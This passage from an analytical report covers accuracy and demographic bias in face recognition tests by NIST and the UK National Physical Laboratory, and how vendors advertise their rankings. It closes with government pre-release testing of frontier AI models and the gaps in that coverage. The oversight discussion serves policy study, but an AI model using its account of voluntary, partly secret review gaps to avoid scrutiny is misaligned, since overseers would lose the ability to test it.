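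The groups with the highest false negative rates differed between mugshots and border photographs. In mugshots, Asian people and American Indians had the highest rates, and Black and white people had the lowest. In border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. Police photographers use a standard setup designed to produce good pictures of everyone, while border officers work quickly in whatever light they have. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the program's page on these effects, mentions two common faults, underexposing dark skin and not adjusting the camera for very tall or short people. Mugshot results alone would therefore have misled a buyer about which travelers had the most false negatives. False positives are different, according to the page, because they occur even in pristine photographs, mainly between people who look alike.

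Nearly all deployed systems apply one threshold to everyone. Grother and colleagues criticized academic studies that set a separate threshold for each group to equalize false positive rates, then compared miss rates. This method hides the difference in false positive rates between groups, which is the larger one, and misstates the difference in miss rates.

The differences persisted in the September 2026 results, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). In one of Grother's examples from June 2026, an Innovatrics algorithm was set to a threshold with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35, the actual rate was about 1 in 24,000 in Eastern Europe and 1 in 1,550 in West Africa. An agency in Ghana that relied on the nominal rate would get about twenty times as many false matches as it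 expected. In a search example with a nominal rate of 1 in 500, false positives occurred in 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

### Tests with cameras and volunteers

The US Department of Homeland Security has run scenario tests called Biometric Technology Rallies since 2018, at a facility in Maryland. Companies supply cameras or matching algorithms, and volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint. The 2020 rally used 582 volunteers and 60 combinations of camera system and algorithm, and compared people with and without masks:

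| | Median combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Without masks | about 93% identified | about 100% |
| With masks | about 77% identified | about 96% |

Even without masks, the typical combination of camera and algorithm failed on about 7% of volunteers. The leading algorithms of the time missed a fraction of one percent of NIST's mugshots, although they searched a far larger gallery of 12 million people. Much of the difference probably came from the photographs, because the cameras had only a few seconds to capture a moving person. Testing each camera with several algorithms helps locate the fault. If every algorithm does badly with one camera, the agency should replace that camera.

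The department later ran a series on remote identity validation, in which people prove who they are from home with a phone. It separately tested whether software could do three things: spot a fake identity document, match a selfie to the photograph on the document, and tell a live person from a picture or mask. An honest applicant has to pass all three steps. If each step independently accepted 97% of honest people, only about 91% would pass, so a system with an excellent face matcher could still reject many of them. Companies choose whether to enter these tests, as they do with NIST's, so adding real cameras does not reduce the selection effect.

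### The software British police use

In Britain, the police and the Home Office have commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test software they already use or plan to use. Vendors therefore don't choose whether to take part or which version to send.

The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested an NEC product for London's Metropolitan Police in three uses, including live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Volunteers whose photographs were on the watchlist walked past the cameras during police deployments. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognized them 89% of the time. It raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 people. Differences in false alerts between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at this setting,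 but false alerts were so rare that only a very large difference could have been significant. At lower thresholds, Black people triggered significantly more false alerts than other groups.

NEC's product was much less accurate with live cameras than with still photographs. The same study found that it returned the right person every time when officers searched with good still photographs, and NIST had measured a miss rate of 0.3% for NEC-3 on mugshots. The live system missed 11%. It had to match moving faces in a crowd, at a threshold strict enough to avoid sending officers too many alerts.

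The second test covered the software behind the Police National Database, which police forces search after a crime using a picture of an unknown suspect. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec. The 401 volunteers came from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras, and posed for custody-style, smartphone and ordinary camera pictures and selfies. The laboratory put one custody-style picture of each volunteer in a database with about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

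With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The results at stricter settings show what this near-perfect figure leaves out:

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
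| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At the 0.80 setting, Black women had a false positive rate of 9.9% and Black men 0.4%. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, but chance does not explain the gap between them and Black men. At 0.90, the strictest setting, the software returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

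Police use a setting that finds more than 99% of the people who are in the database, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In the table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false positives are large. This was partly deliberate. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully resisted a more accurate setup because it gave them fewer potential suspects.

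Cognitec's best-known 2018 entry failed to rank the right person first in 0.9% of NIST's mugshot searches, about ten times Cognitec's failure rate in the National Physical Laboratory's police test. The software versions differed, but NIST's task was also harder. Its gallery was more than sixty times as large, and its pictures of the same person could be many years apart, whereas the volunteers' pictures in the police test all dated from 2022. Photographers also retook any of the volunteers' pictures that were blurred or showed closed eyes, and the faces had about 200 pixels between the eyes, far more than in most surveillance stills.

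The British test used the right software but fairly easy pictures, and the National Physical Laboratory itself classed it as a technology test. Its 99.9% result is good evidence about searches with clear, recent photographs but weak evidence about searches with pictures from a shop's security camera. The software was also old. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached 5.9 by the time the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. For a planned replacement service, the government commissioned a test of an algorithm from the French company Idemia, according to a Home Office *Summary* (2025), which gives it a chance to change its mind before a national service depends on the product.

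### How many alerts are right?

A low false alert rate doesn't guarantee that most alerts are right, because that also depends on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose 60,000 people pass a live camera with the error rates from the 2023 test and a watchlist of 10,000. The system raises about ten false alerts, one for every 6,000 people. The number of true alerts is 89% of however many wanted people are in the crowd:

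| Wanted people in the crowd | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 15% |

The software, threshold and error rates are the same in every row. If p is the share of passers-by who are wanted, h the hit rate and f the false alert rate, the share of alerts that are correct is ph / (ph + (1 − p)f). With these figures, true and false alerts are equally common when about one person in 5,300 is wanted. A police force that places its camera where it expects to find wanted people will therefore report much better results than one that places it on an ordinary street. A shorter watchlist would cut the false alerts to about one, but it would leave out some of the wanted people in the crowd.

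These predictions can be compared with police records from the street. The Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised ten false alerts, or about one per 300,000 faces. A rate of one in 6,000 would have produced more than 500. A stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference, since the force had moved to a threshold of 0.64, and the 2023 test recorded no false alerts at that setting. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. That is too few cases to estimate a rate, but it is a reason not to treat the earlier finding of no significant difference as settled.

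The police record is better than the test for measuring false alerts, since 3 million passers-by is a far larger sample than any group of volunteers. It can't be used to measure misses, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unrecognized. The miss rate of 11% comes from the test with volunteers, and a stricter threshold would have raised it.

### Separating the causes

When a system performs worse in the field than in NIST's tests, the buyer needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. A tester can find the cause by changing one factor at a time.

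The threshold is the easiest factor to check, because the tester can rerun the same searches at another setting. In the Cognitec test, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 with the same software raised the hit rate by 8 percentage points and increased false positives from none to a third of searches. To isolate the effect of the images, the tester keeps the database and threshold fixed and searches for each person twice, first with a good portrait and then with a typical surveillance still.

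Database size and population are harder to separate. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, Wilding and Boffey reported, about a hundred times as many as the test database. But the false positive rate depends more on the number of similar people than on the total. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests that the National Physical Laboratory used for comparison. If they make up the same share of the national database, it contains around 190,000 pictures of them, about six times the 30,000 in the test. The formula for searches then gives a false positive rate for Black women of nearly 50% at a threshold of 0.80, up from 9.9%. Using the hundredfold increase in total size instead would give a rate near 100%. Both results are rough, since false matches may cluster on a few faces, but either would change how officers should treat a returned candidate.

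Results also depend on who is searched for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70, first with equal numbers of searches for each group and then in proportion to arrests. The share of searches for people not in the database that still returned a candidate fell from 34% to 13%. Black women's share of the top false candidates fell from 37% to 9%, and white men's rose from 4% to 29%. These shares changed because the second calculation included more pictures of white men, not because the algorithm was fairer. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm.

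The purpose of a search also affects who an error can harm. In a search after a crime, the unknown person in the picture loses nothing if the software returns someone else, but the person it wrongly returns from the database may become a suspect. Two police forces with the same software and database could expose different groups to that risk because they investigate different crimes.

The last cause is the people who use the output. In an investigation without a threshold, the software always returns a list, so every search for someone who isn't in the database yields false candidates, and only human reviewers can reject them. If reviewers wrongly accept somebody in 5% of those searches, the system's false positive rate is 5%, however good the algorithm. More than one officer typically reviews candidates from the British database, but the laboratory did not test the officers. Grother considers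 software far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, particularly when the people are tired, rushed or untrained. He thinks people may do better at ruling out a match, for example by noticing a small feature that appears in only one picture. A tester can measure this by giving officers candidate lists with known answers and comparing their decisions with the software's ranking.

### Testing on the buyer's own images

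*Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues, 2020), by four Stanford researchers, proposes a procedure for buyers and distinguishes two reasons why a published result may not apply to the buyer's own use. One is domain shift, where the buyer's images or population differ from those in the test. The other is institutional shift, where organizations act differently on the same output.

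Under their protocol, the vendor should disclose which images it used for training and testing, and give buyers and outside researchers enough access to run their own tests. The buyer then collects a sample of images from its own setting, labels who is in them, and measures both kinds of error by group and by conditions such as lighting. It does this before buying and again at intervals, because the software, the cameras and the people in front of them change. To deal with institutional shift, the buyer compares the decisions its staff make with and without the software, ideally assigning cases at random.

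For a police force, the hardest part is getting the labels. It can take them from solved cases, where it knows who was in the picture, but it may have solved many of these because a face search found the right person. If so, the people the software missed are more likely to be in the unsolved files, and a miss rate measured on solved cases would be too low. This would be another selection effect, this time created by the buyer. The force could avoid it by using only cases solved by other means, such as fingerprints or DNA, and running the face searches afterwards.

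Measuring misses doesn't require a huge sample. If the true miss rate is 5%, a test with 1,000 searches will usually measure it to within about 1.4 percentage points. Several pictures of one person provide less information than the same number of pictures of different people, because searches for the same person tend to succeed or fail together. In the Cognitec test, the standard error of the overall hit rate was 0.7 points, compared with about 0.5 if the 3,513 searches had been independent. Measuring false positives takes far more data. If 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database produce no false positives, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which is too high for a camera that scans thousands of people a day.

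Vendors and laboratories can reasonably reply that field results don't rank products fairly. Suppose product A misses 1% of people in portraits and 10% in surveillance stills, while product B misses 2% and 15%. A is better on both. But if 80% of searches by A's customers use stills and 90% of searches by B's use portraits, A will miss 8.2% in the field and B only 3.3%. A buyer who compared these field results would choose B, the worse product. NIST avoids this problem by running every algorithm on the same images.

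The example also shows the limit of the reply, because A's customers still miss 8.2% of the people they search for, and they would not have expected that from a portrait result of 1%. Grother and colleagues recommended using both public and local tests. They wrote that public test data can inform a system's owners, but that owners would usually learn more by measuring their own algorithm on their own images, perhaps with a testing laboratory's help. A buyer can use NIST's results to draw up a shortlist, then run two or three products on its own pictures to choose between them and set the threshold.

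## Reporting results so that rankings are not over-read

A buyer drawing up a shortlist may read a vendor's press release before NIST's tables. NIST publishes dozens of error rates for each algorithm, and a press release has room for only a few, so the vendor chooses which ones that buyer sees first.

### From a table to a product claim

In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), part of the French company IDEMIA, announced that its algorithm ranked "#1 in most of the tested scenarios" in NIST's one-to-many face test. The company named the mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people, and a border scenario with visa photographs. It gave no error rates, and no rankings for the scenarios it didn't win. It also reported that its error rate in the border scenario had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. That could mean a fall from 5% to under 3%, or from 0.5% to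 under 0.3%.

Counting first places can also mislead, because some of NIST's categories overlap. In 2023 they included mugshots searched against 1.6 million people, mugshots searched against 12 million, mugshots taken more than 12 years apart, and webcam pictures searched against mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Newer algorithms join incumbent facial recognition developers among accuracy leaders*. An algorithm that is especially good with mugshots can win several categories because of that one strength.

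The announcement also put IDEMIA in the "top tier" for fairness and said users could be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations. NIST measures how error rates differ between groups of people, but does not assess whether anyone's use of the software is legal.

IDEMIA's entry in another NIST test, of latent fingerprints (the marks people leave at crime scenes), shows what a vendor's emphasis can leave out. The company's publicity in June 2026 stressed speed, as Biometric Update (2026) reported in *Idemia emphasizes speed advantage in latest NIST ELFT fingerprint evaluation*. NIST (2026) summarizes the same entry on one page, with its place among 22 algorithms:

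| Measure | IDEMIA | Best result | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that rank the right person first | 96.1% | 99.3% | 10th |
| Average search time | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2nd |
| Average time to process a latent print | 11 seconds | 0.39 seconds | 19th |
| Database storage | 296.2 GB | 29.5 GB | 12th |

The claim about speed was fair. Processing the print took 11 seconds, which was slow by comparison but adds little to a two-minute search. IDEMIA's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 39 out of 1,000 searches. The hit rates that two rivals had reported earlier in the year imply 18 such failures per 1,000 for ROC (Rank One Computing) and 14 for Innovatrics. A police force that cares most about solving old cases might well accept a slower search to get those extra matches.

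Vendors can also claim a higher rank by comparing themselves with fewer competitors. ROC (2025) described its face recognition software as the leading American-made solution. When Innovatrics ranked tenth in a border scenario in 2024, Biometric Update's *New algorithms shuffle NIST 1:N facial recognition leaderboard* noted that this put it in the top three among providers of complete biometric identification systems. Such comparisons can be useful, for instance to an agency that may only buy American products, but readers also need the overall rank.

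Paravision's *Performance Assessment* (2020) ranked companies by the best place any of their versions achieved on each measure. Paravision stated this method openly, but a company with seven versions has more chances to place high than a company with one, and its best places on two measures may belong to two different products.

If a benchmark has enough categories, a vendor that is only as accurate as its competitors will usually come first in at least one. If ten vendors were equally accurate and chance alone decided the winner of each of ten independent categories, each vendor would have a 65% chance of at least one first place (1 − 0.9^10). The real figure would be lower, since categories that share photographs tend to have the same winner.

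### How much a small difference means

In NIST's September 2019 identification report, a Microsoft algorithm had the lowest miss rate, 0.038%, or 58 misses in 154,549 searches of a gallery of 640,000 people. A miss meant that the right person was not among the first 50 candidates. Running the same software on the same photographs again would give the same 58 misses. The rate is uncertain because another set of photographs of the same kind would have contained a few more or a few fewer difficult ones.

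For rare errors, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, which is 7.6 for 58 misses. Two standard errors either side of 58 gives a range of about 43 to 73. If a rival missed 70 searches in a separate test, the standard error of the difference would be √(58 + 70), or 11.3. Two equally good algorithms would differ by 12 or more misses about 29% of the time, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. NEC's algorithm missed about 0.08% of searches on this task, or around 124, and was clearly behind.

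The gap of 12 would hardly matter in practice even if it were real. It amounts to one extra miss in about 12,900 searches, or about two a year at the 25,102 searches that San Diego's agencies ran in 2018.

The calculation above treats the two results as if they came from different photographs. NIST runs every algorithm on the same searches, which allows a sharper comparison. The searches that both algorithms miss, or both get right, provide no evidence about which is better, so the tester can set them aside and look only at those where just one failed. Here are two invented ways in which algorithm A could miss 58 and algorithm B 70:

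| | Mostly the same misses | Mostly different misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 55 | 10 |
| Only A misses | 3 | 48 |
| Only B misses | 15 | 60 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if A and B are equally good | 0.8% | 29% |

If A and B were equally good, a search that only one of them missed would be equally likely to be missed by either. A split of 15 to 3 would then be surprising, but a split of 60 to 48 would not. This is McNemar's test. The separate ranges for A and B, 43 to 73 and 54 to 86, overlap in both cases, so comparing them would hide the real difference in the first case.

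The first case is probably closer to the truth for leading algorithms, because some of the misses NIST counted came from mislabeled and faceless pictures in its mugshot collection, which every accurate algorithm should fail to match. Outsiders can't make the paired comparison from the totals. NIST would have to publish how many searches only one of the two algorithms missed, which would reveal almost nothing about the photographs.

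The choice of measure can change the leader too. These are the miss rates of one NEC and one Microsoft algorithm on the 12 million people in the 2019 report:

| What counted as a miss | Photographs enrolled | NEC | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not first | Most recent only | 0.31% | 0.52% |
| Right person not in first 50 | Most recent only | 0.25% | 0.21% |
| The same, after removing bad labels and unsuitable images | Most recent only | 0.08% | 0.09% |
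| Right person not in first 50 | All available | 0.09% | 0.06% |

NEC leads in the first and third rows, and Microsoft in the second and fourth. Either company could have advertised a win. To choose between them, a buyer would need to know how many candidates its officers review and how many photographs it keeps of each person. Other NIST tests have the same problem. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reported that the ranking changed with the image resolution, the age threshold and the weight given to different ages.

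Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that vendors were converging in accuracy. If this continues, rankings will become less informative. A low rank can already sound worse than it is. In March 2026, Iris ID's best rank in the one-to-one test was 112th, on border photographs, with a false non-match rate of 1.08% at a setting where one in a million pairs of different people would match (Biometric Update). That is several times the error rate of the best software, but it may be good enough for a small office that can ask people to try again.

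### What the main results page leaves out

Grother and colleagues explain that NIST's main page lists only each developer's two newest algorithms, so NIST archives the oldest when a third arrives.

Suppose Acme's first version misses 0.3% of people, its second is faster but misses 0.5%, and its third misses 0.6%. The main page would show only the second and third, so Acme would look less accurate than the software some of its customers already have. Showing only the two latest submissions can also help a developer with a bad result. Two more submissions, which take at least eight months at NIST's permitted rate, would move the bad result off the main page, though its report would stay in the archive.

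When NIST acquires a new collection of photographs, it does not rerun every archived version of an algorithm on it. This matters most to existing customers, because agencies often have archived versions installed. A police force deciding whether to upgrade wants to compare its old version with the new one on the same photographs, but NIST may have results for only the new version. Not rerunning everything saves a good deal of computing, but NIST could make an exception for archived versions that a public agency reports still using.

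A claim about rank also needs a date. TrueSight Laboratories rose up the one-to-many leaderboard, as Singal reported, about a month after IDEMIA's announcement.

Comparisons between editions need the same care. When NIST removed unsuitable images in 2021, miss rates fell more for galleries with one recent photograph per person than for galleries with every available photograph. Cleaning the data, rather than any change in the software, made the galleries of recent photographs the more accurate of the two, reversing the earlier result.

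### When a score becomes a condition of sale

Virginia was the first US state to require a NIST evaluation for face recognition used by police, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* required an algorithm to achieve at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant NIST datasets, with "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. The state's purchasing division kept a list of approved algorithms, and the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) reported that every algorithm on it had reached 98% on at least three datasets in the one-to-many test or at least five in the one-to-one test.

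The list set a weak standard for police searches. A vendor could qualify without entering the one-to-many test. For searches, the list relied on how often the correct person ranked first, with no threshold applied, so the 98% figure did not limit false positives.

Whether an algorithm met the 98% threshold also depended on the photographs. All four of the October 2018 algorithms compared earlier would have passed on mugshots but failed on press and amateur pictures, which are probably closer to many crime-scene images. Even an official summary, the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), overstated the rule by describing it as 98% "across all demographic groups", which the statute did not require.

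A rule like this should bring in vendors that would otherwise stay away, at least those that want Virginia's business. It also changes how much they gain from improving their software. A vendor at 97.5% has a strong reason to improve by half a point, and perhaps to keep submitting until a version passes. A vendor at 99% gains nothing under the rule by reaching 99.9%, even though its customers would then have a tenth as many misses.

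The directive also told police to confirm with the vendor that the algorithm they were using had met the standard. The check was sensible, but an agency would have had to repeat it after every update. The State Police's supplier updated its algorithms automatically during routine maintenance, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025).

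Nobody can tell whether the rule made police searches more accurate, because there were hardly any to examine. No police department reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024, though three of the 154 departments in a later survey said they had. Most of the others had never considered it, often for lack of money or staff. The law expired on July 1, 2026. Campus police now can't buy or use the technology unless a statute expressly allows it.

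Buyers can influence vendors even without a law. ROC announced in 2026 that it led a NIST fingerprint test for one class of prints, in which people press four fingers of each hand and then both thumbs on a scanner. The announcement, published by Identity Week, said that buyers of national identity and border systems give this class heavy weight. Such weighting gives vendors good reason to work hardest on those prints. That helps a border agency that collects them, but it may not help a detective with a smudged print from a window.

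Results from NIST's MINEX III fingerprint test go into a list of software that complies with the rules for US federal employees' identity cards. One company's software may write the fingerprint data on a card and another's may read it, so NIST tests whether each product works with its competitors' products. To get on the list, a vendor has to optimize compatibility in a standard format, and a more accurate proprietary format would not help. A pass mark makes sense here because a card that the next agency can't read is useless, however well the software scores on other measures. Vendors that don't sell to this market have little reason to enter, so the list is a poor guide to the fingerprint industry as a whole.

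### Limits on publicity and the case for open ranking

NIST has stricter publicity rules for some of its other tests. In its Speaker Recognition Evaluations, which test whether software can tell if two recordings contain the same voice, participants may publish their own results but may not advertise their standing or claim to have won. They also need other participants' consent to compare results publicly. NIST's machine translation evaluations have had similar restrictions.

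Those evaluations work more like research workshops, where participants explain their methods to one another. A laboratory can try a risky idea without a competitor advertising the failure. But a company that mainly wants publicity has less reason to enter, and buyers find it harder to compare products.

The disclaimer in NIST's face recognition reports goes further than the no-endorsement sentence that companies must add to their advertising, warning that the products NIST names are not necessarily the best available for the purpose. Some vendors nevertheless use wording that sounds like NIST approval. NEC's *NIST Validation* page, for example, describes its algorithms as "validated" by NIST, although NIST's validation step has nothing to do with accuracy. The page is otherwise more informative than most, since it names the mugshot test and reports a miss rate of 0.17% at a false positive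 rate of one in 1,000 searches.

The best argument for open ranking is that it rewards improvement. According to NIST, face recognition software became 20 times better at searching a database between 2014 and 2018, and at least 30 developers' algorithms beat the most accurate one from late 2013. NIST believes its free, public tests have fostered such progress. Most of the gain came from a new kind of neural network that developers would surely have adopted anyway. Still, rankings give unknown companies a way to get noticed, and IDEMIA evidently valued a first place enough to announce it.

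A ban on advertising ranks would remove one of vendors' main reasons to take part, and coverage would probably fall. A milder rule would let vendors advertise any rank they earned, as long as they also gave the track, dataset, error rate, threshold and date, with a link to the full results. NIST could add this rule to the participation agreement, which already controls one sentence of the advertising.

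### A model results page

NIST's fingerprint program already publishes several of the details a careful reader needs. *FRIFTE E1N Report Card nec+0002* (2026) gives the dates of NEC's first and final submissions and marks the information that NEC supplied and NIST did not verify. *FRIFTE E1N Report Card identy+0001* (2026) lists a hash of each configuration file, which customers could compare with their installed copies. The hashes use MD5, an old method. A vendor could deliberately create two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a newer method such as SHA-256 would be safer.

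A results page for a state's police forces could combine these details with the coverage table described earlier. This one uses invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Acme Search 4.2, on sale since March 2026; SHA-256 hash attached |
| Attempts | Third submission; links to the first two results |
| Conditions | One-to-many search of 1.6 million people; frontal mugshots; one false alarm per 1,000 searches for people not in the database |
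| Result | 1,236 misses in 154,549 searches, or 0.80% (95% range 0.76% to 0.84%) |
| Place | Between 4th and 9th of 60; the best algorithm missed 0.50% |
| Other photographs | Webcam pictures 2.1%; profile views 30% |
| Coverage | Tested products handle 70% of the state's searches |
| Known non-participants | Product C (20% of searches, one-to-one test only); product D (7%) |
| Unidentified | 3% of searches |
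| Not tested | Cameras, human reviewers, the police forces' own databases |

The range of places comes from paired comparisons. Three algorithms were clearly better than Acme's and five were too close to separate from it, so its true place could be anywhere from 4th to 9th. A vendor could still advertise "as high as 4th", but readers could look up the full range.

NIST could fill in most of the rows itself, but the state would have to supply coverage and non-participants because those depend on which products its police use. Listing a company as untested might look like an accusation, so the company should be able to give a reason on the page. Amazon's argument that Rekognition could not run in isolation would then have appeared beside Amazon's name, along with the share of police searches for which no NIST result existed.

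## Which frontier models governments test, and on what terms

No government publishes a results page like that for frontier models. Official announcements and press reports are enough for a rough coverage table, though. The main US tester is CAISSI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and went by the name CAISI from June 2025 until autumn 2026. Its British counterpart is UK AISI. In early December 2026 the public record looked like this:

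| Developer | Agreement | Tester | Before or after release | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | CAISSI, UK AISI | Both | Joint reports in 2024; more recently, scores in reports on Chinese models |
| Google DeepMind, xAI | May 2026 | CAISSI | Both allowed | None found |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | CAISSI, reportedly UK AISI | Both allowed | None found |
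| Meta | None in June 2026; later status unclear | Unknown | Unknown | None found |
| Amazon, Nvidia | None announced | Unknown | Unknown | None found |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (China) | None known | CAISSI, UK AISI | After | Yes |
| Any developer's internal models | Depends on the developer | CAISSI has tested some unreleased models | Before, if at all | No |

An agreement shows that a company is willing to have its models tested by CAISI, but not that any particular model has been tested. The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI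 in May 2026. The agreements allow testing before and after public release, some of it in classified settings, and staff from other agencies may take part. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Microsoft also signed an agreement with UK AISI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

NIST reported that by May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not list the evaluations. Because several evaluations can cover one model, outsiders cannot tell from the total how many models the center tested, or what share of frontier models that represents.

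In June, Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, called Meta the lone holdout among major US developers. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that Meta hoped to sign soon, but there appears to be no public confirmation that it did. Whether Meta was alone depends on which companies count as major. Amazon and Nvidia also develop large models, and neither is among the five companies whose agreements the center has announced. NIST's phrase "a substantial majority" of the face recognition industry also depended on which companies were counted.

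Companies don't publish the usage figures needed to weight this table. Weighting by use may also be wrong for some purposes. For example, a legislature worried about hacking cares most about the most capable model, even if only a few hundred people have access to it.

The developer may keep that model for its own staff to use for writing code or doing research. A list of products would leave it out, and outsiders may not know it exists. NIST's announcement shows that companies sometimes submit unreleased models, but not whether those models were awaiting release or meant only for internal use.

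### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a further route for testing, limited to hacking. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text. The process works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), consulting other offices, develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. They also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
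2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing reaches that level.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA.
4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
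5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, none of this can be read as a mandatory license or permit, so steps 2 and 4 happen only if the developer wants them to, and a company with a worrying model can choose not to ask. The agencies could still run the benchmark on a model that anyone can download or buy, since step 1 isn't limited to models that companies submit. But they can't do this with a closed model before its release, which is when the order is supposed to help. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined, the criteria were narrow or the review was too short.

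The criteria concern only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. The agreements with the center are broader and could cover such a model.

The review period was 90 days in an unsigned draft of the order, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The center dated its report on one Chinese model 22 days after the model's release, and published preliminary results on another after a week. So 30 days is probably enough to run a set of existing benchmarks, but it leaves little time to investigate anything unexpected. The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, so the government may have longer before the general public gets the model. If the company never plans to release a model, there is no date to count back from.

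Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for vendors to tune their models to the test, which is also why NIST keeps its test photographs secret. But NIST publishes its methods and error rates, while the method here is secret too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA knows more about hacking than almost any other body, and its director has to consult several other officials. But they all serve the same administration, so consulting them is a weak substitute for an outside check.

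Companies may also feel less free than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggested that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer might cooperate early to avoid a sudden order, or it might hesitate for fear that a frank test would provoke one. In the model of disclosure described earlier, that fear makes testing less attractive, most of all to the companies with the most dangerous models.

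### A framework outsiders can't read

The order gave the agencies 60 days to write the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official told Reuters that the tests were final but gave no details about the metrics or how the government would report results (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day.

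Nolan (2026) reported that week, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that companies outside the leading group were unhappy that the rules were private. A small developer that can't see the framework can't judge whether its next model might be covered or how much work a review would involve.

The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. So nobody outside the process can check which companies take part, whether they must submit the version they will release, or how many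 attempts they get. NIST has publicly answered all of these questions for face recognition, although its answer about prototypes was unwelcome to buyers.

A separate accord from September relies on the companies to monitor themselves. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI). In December they agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. These pledges are also voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord covers Meta and Nvidia, which had no announced testing agreement, but companies choose and hire their own auditors, so the audits are not government tests. Microsoft has a testing agreement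 but did not sign the accord.

### A small center, closer to the White House

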